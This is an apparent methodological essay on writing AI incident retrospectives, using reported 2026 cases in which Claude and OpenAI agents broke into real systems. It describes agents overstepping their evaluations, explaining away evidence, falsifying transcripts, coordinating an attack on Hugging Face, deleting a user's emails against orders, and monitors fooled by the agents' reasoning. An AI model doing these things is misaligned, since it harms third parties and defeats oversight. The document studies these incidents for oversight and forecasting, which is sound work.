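Even this denominator may be too broad. The research model looked for other targets when it could not reach the fictional one, and Opus 4.7 also had trouble reaching its target. The most comparable runs would be those with an open connection and an unreachable target. Anthropic could report how many times it ran that evaluation on Opus 4.7. Four attacks in four runs would mean that the model almost always does this in that situation, while four in 400 would mean that it does so occasionally.

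All these rates combine propensity and capability, because a run counts only if Claude tried to break in and succeeded. To separate the two, a forecaster needs the number of runs in which Claude tried and failed. A search for incidents of "similar or worse severity" would tend to leave those runs out, since failed attacks usually do less harm.

Failures within a run matter too. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. That does not mean its success rate was 1 in 9,000, because scanning a target is not the same as attacking it. Anthropic first reported that the model had also got into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this the next day to say that it had tried several and got into one. The correction lowered the success rate but left the number of attempts unchanged.

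### What zero cases can prove

Suppose an agent runs 100 times in a sealed test environment and never escapes. Its true escape rate could still be above zero. At a rate of 3%, the chance of no escapes in 100 independent runs would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A much higher rate would make this result very unlikely, so 3% is a reasonable upper limit.

The same reasoning works for any number of runs. To find the highest rate p that still leaves a 5% chance of no events in n runs, solve

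(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a case, the upper limit is about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that something happens less than once in a million runs, a company needs about three million such runs.

A small number of cases is also consistent with a wide range of rates. This range is usually given as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The table gives the interval for the average number of cases that the same number of runs would produce.

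| Cases found | 95% interval for the average number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 |

(The first row has 3.7 instead of 3 because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5% at one end.)

Dividing by the number of runs turns these figures into rates. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs give an interval from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. This sixfold range is small compared with the 2,900-fold effect of changing the denominator, so forecasters should usually decide what to count before they worry about the interval.

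### Runs that share an environment

The interval for six break-ins assumes that the runs were independent, but four of the six were runs of the same evaluation, with the same open connection and the same confusing name. If Irregular had chosen a different name for its fictional company, that might have prevented all four break-ins. Treating them as one event leaves three cases, and the interval widens to between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000.

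Clean runs have the same problem. A thousand runs in one well-sealed environment are good evidence about that environment, but the next one may have an open connection. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a formula for the effective number of runs:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each environment, and ρ measures how similar results are within an environment. If ρ is 0, sharing an environment makes no difference. If ρ is 1, every run in an environment has the same result, so repeat runs there add no information.

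Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times in each of ten environments and sees no escapes. If ρ, the correlation between runs in the same environment, is 0.1, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 92 independent runs. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the escape rate of about 3.3%, rather than the 0.3% it would give if all 1,000 runs were independent. If ρ is 0.5, the runs provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the limit is about 15%. Nobody can calculate ρ from a record with no escapes, but readers can try several values if the retrospective gives the number of environments as well as the number of runs.

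A shared cause weakens some conclusions more than others. All four of Anthropic's incidents depended on an internet connection that should have been closed, so they are weak evidence about how often evaluations in general are open to the internet. But they involved four different models, so they are better evidence that the willingness to attack was not limited to one model, although all four came from the same company and probably shared much of their training.

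### How many cases did the search miss?

A search can miss a case because nobody included the transcript or because the reviewer failed to recognise what was in it. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it did not include the transcripts, so a better reviewer would not have helped.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before the summer the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for common behaviour but often misses rare incidents. A random 10% sample would have a 90% chance of missing any particular run, and a 48% chance of missing all seven runs that broke into real systems.

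The widest scan caught all four known incidents, but this result cannot rule out a high miss rate. A scan that catches only half of all cases would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew about these four incidents and could have noticed if the scan had missed them.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the scan did not flag would give only a loose limit on the number of missed cases. If staff read 3,000 and found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.1%, or 472,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts.

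A better check would be for staff to hide 60 realistic transcripts of break-ins among the rest and run the scan without telling the reviewing model. If the model found all 60, its miss rate for cases like these would probably be below 5%. In some of the planted transcripts, the agent's reasoning should describe the target as simulated, because Anthropic found that such reasoning would probably have led one of its monitors to miss the Mythos 5 incident.

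A writer can use an estimate of the miss rate to correct the count. If a search catches 80% of cases and finds four, the best estimate of the total is five. In a two-stage scan, the shares multiply, so if each stage catches 90% of the cases that reach it, the scan catches 81% overall. The correction applies only to the transcripts the company searched, so it cannot account for a set of transcripts like the one Anthropic overlooked in July.

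### What counts as one incident?

Anthropic counted Opus 4.7's four runs as one incident because they hit the same company. The July attack on Hugging Face also counts as one, although about 700 agents took part. A trend in the number of incidents would give both the same weight.

Editors of public databases have struggled for years with how to count incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss a Dutch scandal in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefits fraud against many families. An editor could record one long incident or a separate one for each family. The start date is also unclear because outsiders don't know exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use. The editors proposed attaching repeated failures with the same system and cause to the original incident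 as "variants".

One catalogue can record another's total as a single incident. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's automated incident monitor, is based on news that another project had logged more than 300 cases in a month. The monitor classified that news as an AI incident.

A retrospective can avoid most of this confusion by giving several counts, so that forecasters can choose the unit that fits their question. For Opus 4.7, the counts would be one organisation, one evaluation, four runs and four agents. For Hugging Face, they would include one organisation and about 700 agents.

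### METR's catalogue

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents shows what agents have done, but not how often they do it. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public ones, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.

The seven-to-one ratio of Anthropic cases to OpenAI cases is at least as likely to reflect how much each company published as how often its models misbehave. Anthropic's documents on Mythos Preview alone supplied 13 cases, and a company that published nothing would have supplied none.

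METR's own cases are a selection too. It found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. In 25 of the 44 incidents (57%), the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. That percentage can't be used as the rate of deception among misbehaving agents, because a case with both features is more interesting and so was probably more likely to be included.

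Selection can hide serious cases as well as ordinary ones. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. A forecaster can use the catalogue to show that a behaviour exists, but its worst entry may not be the worst incident that has occurred.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory counts cases in which AI systems appear to act against their users' wishes or deceive them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. The observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). A Chinese news story, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the exact figures as 306 cases in July and 158 in June.

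The Observatory finds its cases on the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method, using data from October 2025 to March 2026. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

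The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have reduced the count by 74%. Two human experts sometimes disagreed when scoring a test set of 52 posts, and many real cases probably lie close to the cut-off.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. To check whether people were talking more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this increase with the increase in posts that passed the first screening, which was a factor of 1.7. Negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3. More talk therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in incidents.

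But dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9, which greater use of agents could explain. Several widely used agents and agent tools came out during those months. People may also have become better at documenting what they saw, which would put more posts above the threshold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and say their method cannot supply the denominator, the number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved but did not.

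The jump from June to July is also weak evidence of a trend because July may only have returned to the level of late winter. The study's last month had 319 incidents and July had 306, about ten a day in each, though the two are comparable only if the Observatory was still counting in the same way. The total of 1,664 for 2026 supports this reading if it covers January to July, because the average would then be about 238 a month and June would be unusually quiet.

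Chance is a poor explanation for the jump. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the true ratio of July cases to June cases would be about 1.6 to 2.3. Something changed, but the interval doesn't show what. The attack on Hugging Face became public in mid-July, and people who had just read about agents that escaped their tests may have been quicker to post about their own agents.

Catalogues that draw on different sources also grow at different speeds. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents in May, June and July, fewer than half as many as the Observatory logged in July alone. The Observatory includes many small cases that never reach the news and, according to Eastern Eye, stresses that most of its cases caused no significant harm. It still misses many cases, because people who work under confidentiality rules cannot post their transcripts and some users don't recognise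 what they have seen.

A rising count can still prompt researchers to look for a cause, and individual cases can prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. The count would be good evidence about the agents themselves if companies published how many hours their agents worked each month. If cases per agent-hour doubled while the search method and public attention stayed the same, the agents, or the kind of work people gave them, would probably have changed.

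### What to write down

The table lists the fields that a retrospective needs, with what Anthropic reported about its searches and the four incidents.

| Field | What to record | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Runs in which the agent tried, and comparable runs in which it could have tried | 7 runs that broke in, with no count of runs that really had internet access |
| Failures | Runs in which it tried and got nowhere | No count given with the scans |
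| Partial successes | How far each attempt got before it stopped | The research model tried several neighbouring systems and got into one |
| Near misses | Cases in which a barrier or luck prevented harm | "Various" faulty test set-ups that models used without harming outside systems |
| How the case came to light | Alarm, complaint, routine review or special search | Special search after OpenAI's disclosure, with the fourth found while gathering transcripts for METR |
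| What the company searched | Number and type of records, dates, method, and what it left out | 141,006 cybersecurity runs, then about 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
| Chance of a missed case | Share of planted or known cases that the search caught | The first search missed one of the four, and the widest scan caught all four |

The writer should not record a blank in any of these rows as a zero, because "no near misses" could mean that staff read every transcript and found none, or that nobody looked. The writer should enter "none found in 5,000 transcripts" in the first case, where the rule of three applies, and "not searched" in the second, where it does not.

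## Test the explanation before publishing it

When Anthropic first described the break-ins it had found in its own records, on July 30, 2026, it got part of the explanation wrong. It wrote that the incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" (a harness is another name for a scaffold) than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intended. Anthropic argued that the open internet connection and the inaccurate prompts had led Claude to mistake real companies for parts of an exercise. Its main evidence was Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude often called the internet a simulation.

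Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic weakened this claim. It admitted that it should not have described Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had two faults of their own. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. The other was recklessness, or persisting with a task when this could cause harm.

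The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the models were only misinformed, the behaviour should disappear once the connection is closed and the prompt is accurate. If they tend to argue away inconvenient evidence, they may do so in other long and difficult tasks.

Anthropic published its first account a week after it began searching, and says the hurry limited its analysis. Publishing early was still useful, because the account of what happened was mostly correct. Investigating causes takes longer. AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the causes of the British incident in October, 80 days after AISI's first report on it.

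### Reading the model's reasoning

Anthropic's main method was still to read what the models wrote as they worked. In a run of nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 wrote early on that one website "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%.

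Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems by showing each result from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been able to recognise a real system, but it rarely did so during the run. A forecaster who relied on the July account would have underestimated this capability.

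The comparison is slightly uneven because the copies had to answer a direct question while the original was working on its task. That difference could explain why the original often didn't mention the matter, but not why it so often called real results simulated.

Anthropic's internal research model, which broke into one company's application and then stopped, was less one-sided. While deliberating about whether the internet was real, it took 31% of the evidence as pointing to real. Separate copies of the model put the figure at 66%.

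This method is limited because models do not write down everything that influences them. Their written reasoning is evidence about why they acted, but like a person's account of their own motives, it may be incomplete or wrong.

### Asking questions partway through

Anthropic also cut off the transcripts at various points, inserted a question from a human, and collected the model's answers. This simulates an interruption that never happened in the original run.

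Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It fell even though the model was seeing more and more evidence that the internet was real.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that the question described as private notes. When it admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

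By contrast, 89% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers described the company it was attacking as real, and 75% included a claim that the model had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model's answers acknowledged every time that it had none.

That last result needs some caution because the question strongly hints at the right answer. Anthropic found that the wording of its questions affected the replies in general, so a retrospective should print the questions along with the percentages.

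### Resampling with edited evidence

Resampling tests an explanation more directly. The investigator reruns the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript, with and without one change, and compares the results. If a model attacked because it thought the target was simulated, stronger evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

In reruns, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. These signs mostly did not change what the model did. It wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went outside its test environment in about 45%. Only an unambiguous line stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

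Opus 4.7 instead responded to being told that access was not permitted. In unchanged reruns, it interacted with the real company's system about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading. A direct message forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

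These results are the best reason to reject July's single explanation. Clear notices about what is off limits would probably restrain Opus 4.7 in other settings, but weaker hints might do little to restrain Mythos 5.

The timing of an instruction also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A test that measures obedience right after a warning would therefore overstate how well the model behaves later in a long run.

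Resampling has its own weaknesses. The edits may look unnatural, and in longer reruns another Claude model has to invent the results of each action. The earlier part of the transcript also stays in place, so the model may misbehave partly because that part already shows it misbehaving.

### A transcript is one draw

The most encouraging fact in July was that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but warned that the number of cases was small.

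Anthropic later reran the model from the point at which it had recognised the company. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The transcript was accurate, but it recorded only one of the things the model might have done, which can mislead a forecast. Suppose a forecaster in July was weighing whether the model stops 90% or 5.5% of the time in this situation. The one observed stop favours 90% by about 16 to 1, although the reruns point to 5.5%.

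Resampling measures how often the behavior occurs and can also show what that rate depends on. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of reruns, so part of the statement's effect may come from inserting any text at all.

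Even at a rate of 5.5%, the model could eventually have stopped. If each block of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued until its budget ran out. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but longer reruns would help settle it.

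A retrospective should report the number of reruns alongside the rate. One stop in 18 reruns and 11 stops in 200 both give about 5.5%, but the 95% interval is roughly 0.1% to 27% in the first case and 3% to 10% in the second. More reruns from one moment also provide little evidence about other moments, so it is usually better to spread reruns over several points in the transcript.

Capability forecasters can use the same method on the hardest step of an incident. If an agent found an unknown flaw, the company could restart it from just before the discovery and count how often it finds the flaw again. Two successes in 40 would suggest a lucky find, while 36 in 40 would suggest a skill that others should expect to see again. The restart point must come before the crucial clue appears in the transcript.

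### Rebuilding the scenario

A resampled run inherits everything the first agent did. To see what models do when they start from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulation of the situation, with a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits. An AI auditor played the part of the outside world. Anthropic then counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

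| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models at the time, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The figures look more like one very bad model among several moderately bad ones than like steady improvement. With 150 runs, chance could easily produce the gap between 31% and 33%.

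The absolute rates are less trustworthy than the comparison. The auditor tried to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised all the rates, and nobody knows how often agents meet impossible tasks like this one in ordinary use.

A deeper problem is that the models correctly thought they were in a simulation. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it thought the computers were real but the people were bots or actors. The rebuilt scenario therefore cannot show whether the model would have done the same to people it believed were real. The original incident is better evidence on that point because its systems and their owners were real.

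Anthropic also used a rebuilt scenario to test a possible cause of the July attack on Hugging Face. It made the technical steps easy so that the results would depend on the models' willingness to attack, not their skill. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained on tasks encouraging cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding bad behaviour in training contributed to the attack, but doesn't establish how much those rewards contributed in OpenAI's own model.

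Anthropic found one likely contributor to its own incident in Mythos 5's training, though no single cause. It had left out some exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a task was impossible. It trained another version from the same midpoint with a broader set of these exercises. That version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. A company could therefore reduce this propensity considerably in its next model while the model's skills kept growing.

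### Examining the model's internal activity

The last method is to check a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it produces as it processes text, for signs of something it did not write. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the first tool's description indicated that something was real. The second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often in passages about the simulation than in comparable passages (11.6% versus 8.2%).

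Anthropic treats these results as weak. The translation tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the model's written argument for continuing. A forecaster should give these results little weight on their own. They agree with the results of the other methods, but the withdrawal of the July claim does not depend on them.

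### How complete were the records?

All these methods assume that the investigators have the right transcripts. Wijk and colleagues tested this in their report on the Hugging Face attack. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched their transcripts for the action in which an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93. For six others, they could identify an agent that probably wrote the message, but the action was missing.

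So the collection included nearly all the relevant agents and a bit over 90% of their actions on the board. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the share of actions found is about 86% to 97%.

Their first collection had about 285 transcripts and contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so they would also have been useless for estimating how many agents joined the attack. The later collection of about 1,300 came mostly from a simpler search for any transcript that mentioned the board.

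The conclusions changed as the records improved. After the first visit, the investigators could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, they still did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in some transcripts. They also learned then that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one of the group's main organisers.

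The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds. A few estimates, mainly where an agent had rarely seen the time, were much further off, the worst by about nine hours. Such an error could reverse the apparent order of two discoveries and lead investigators to the wrong conclusion about which agent learned from the other.

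The investigators may also have missed some falsified entries, since the ones they found were obvious.

### When AI agents read the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in that time, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of this output. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

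Small changes in an AI reader's instructions can also change a headline figure. The final search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. Neither number means much unless the retrospective states what counted as interest.

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It described one clearly deceptive act without making the deception plain, and a second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first agent may have overstated the concern. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

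Anthropic measured a similar effect with one of its AI monitors. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning's talk of a simulation led it to treat them as acceptable. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results. A retrospective that relies on AI readers should report results with and without the agent's reasoning, since a large gap suggests that the reader has accepted the agent's own account.

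AI graders scored most of Anthropic's experiments too, and staff could not check every score. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. For example, a grader that wrongly reported a stop in 5% of reruns could have produced most of the 5.5% figure. This is unlikely, because the same kind of grading found no stops in the reruns with an invented company name.

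### What to write down

A retrospective usually makes several claims about causes, and they rarely deserve the same confidence. The writer should list them separately, with the evidence for each and the result that would change the writer's mind. An entry for Mythos 5's run could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence | What would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The open connection made the incident possible | Network set-up and transcript | High | Signs that the model could have got out of a sealed environment |
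| Mythos 5 could recognise real systems | Separate copies judged 79% of the results real | Fairly high | Copies that judge simulated results real almost as often |
| It explained evidence away in order to continue | Its reasoning, its answers to questions, and reruns with edited evidence | Medium | Fresh runs in which stronger evidence of reality does reduce attacks |
| It privately doubted that the internet was simulated | Readings of its internal activity | Low | The same readings in a run that really was simulated |

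In the confidence column, a percentage is better than a word if later work could prove the claim right or wrong. The writer should also state how much of the relevant activity the records cover, who or what analysed them, and how many of the results a person checked.

The version history should give the date of each change and the claim it affected. For these incidents, it would read:

- July 30: Anthropic describes three incidents and calls them closer to operational failures.
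- August 3: It corrects the name of the evaluation in which OpenAI's incident occurred.
- August 31: Anthropic announces that a deeper analysis is under way.
- September 9: It withdraws its strong claim about what the models believed and adds a fourth incident.
- September 10: It corrects how long the malicious package was available, from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and how many systems the research model entered.

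The September 9 change should also appear at the top of the July account, where a forecaster who used the original explanation is most likely to see it.

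## Let outsiders check it, and say what was withheld

Anthropic could correct its July explanation because its staff had the transcripts and could rerun the models. Readers had no such access, so they couldn't check the company's account. An outside team with the same access as staff can check such an account before forecasters rely on it. But if the company decides what the team may publish, readers also need to know what was withheld and why.

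### What METR asked for

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

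The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions investigators would ask. Some are about what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether agents deceived people or worked together. Another is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about causes: whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned repairs would remove the cause.

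To answer these questions, investigators would need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with an AI classifier, for example to count similar incidents during training.

METR would also like investigators to be able to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

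The proposal is about propensity, so a capability forecaster would want to add questions. Investigators could answer many of them with the same access. Investigators who can run the model can resample the hardest step, and those with complete transcripts can count the failed attempts.

### What OpenAI allowed

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues began on the evening of July 29, one day after METR published its proposal.

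| What METR asked for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype behind about 95% of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with some gaps |
| Interviews | Staff answered the team's questions |
| Searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits, and a report four weeks after the first visit |

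Forecasters probably lost the most from having no access to the prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test how often the prototype would attack again, or how far one copy would get alone. OpenAI could still allow such tests if it kept the encrypted prototype.

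OpenAI limited the outside review to seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the agents' earlier break-ins on OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The two reports came out on the same day, but that does not mean the outside team confirmed OpenAI's figures.

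### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the questions and the dates, could remove anything not already public, and could decline to invite the investigators back. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and can work with groups like METR.

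Wijk and colleagues have a partial answer. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them much more data when they asked. It also agreed from the start that they could publish the general scope and terms of their work. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the preceding six months, so it could probably have paid for the credits itself, but it could not have bought the transcripts.

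The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to deter companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

This kind of pressure seems more likely to soften a sentence or remove a paragraph than to change a count, so a forecaster can trust the figure of about 700 attackers more than the report's tone. The report also contains findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, such as the falsified transcripts, but these findings did not end the relationship. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

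The scope is harder to correct for, because a company can answer every question in its report accurately and still leave out the one that would have changed a forecast. Here, readers learned a great deal about one week in July and much less about the agents' activities since May.

A federal investigator could examine an incident without being invited, but this would help forecasters only if the investigator also published its evidence, which a government body might withhold too.

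### More access, less evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, says that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

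METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since August 12. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for just over eleven weeks. That is about 28 person-weeks, compared with less than four for the three investigators on site at OpenAI. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews. Although their access was "employee-like", Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

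The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters to capability forecasters, and was not investigating an incident. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

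Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these figures. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it.

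METR therefore learned more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but could share less of the evidence that had persuaded it. At OpenAI, the investigators published detailed counts, examples of the agents' reasoning and a long account of their methods. Readers could use these to question the conclusions and calculate rates that the investigators had not.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders' verdicts are not enough. Nobody has an agreed method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against an agreed standard. The November assessment supports her argument, since METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Another team with the same evidence might have reached a different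 figure.

Bot Mutiny does include one important piece of evidence. It reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A forecaster can weigh those numbers directly, but the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is better treated as well-informed opinion.

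### How to read a redaction statement

A redaction statement is a short notice that explains whether a company removed anything from an outside report and whether the missing material mattered. METR puts one at the top of its reports.

| METR's report | What the company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms | No important redactions beyond those noted in the text |
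| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October 2026 | Remove any part or block publication | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Remove non-public information | Most of the best evidence removed, with a table of what was missing |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, November 2026 | Remove non-public information | Every important redaction described in the text |

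In the August statement, "important" means important to the investigators' conclusions, which were mainly about the agents' behaviour. An agent's token budget may hardly affect a conclusion about why it attacked, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking who else could afford the attack. Wijk and colleagues noted that OpenAI had removed some quantitative details. An outside team should also state which redactions would matter for judging capability.

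The company's power to block publication also affects what "no redactions" means. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic had this power but made no redactions, which is reassuring about that review. But if companies block critical reviews and allow favourable ones, the published reviews are a biased sample, even if each is truthfully labelled "no redactions". The November terms were better in this respect because they let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

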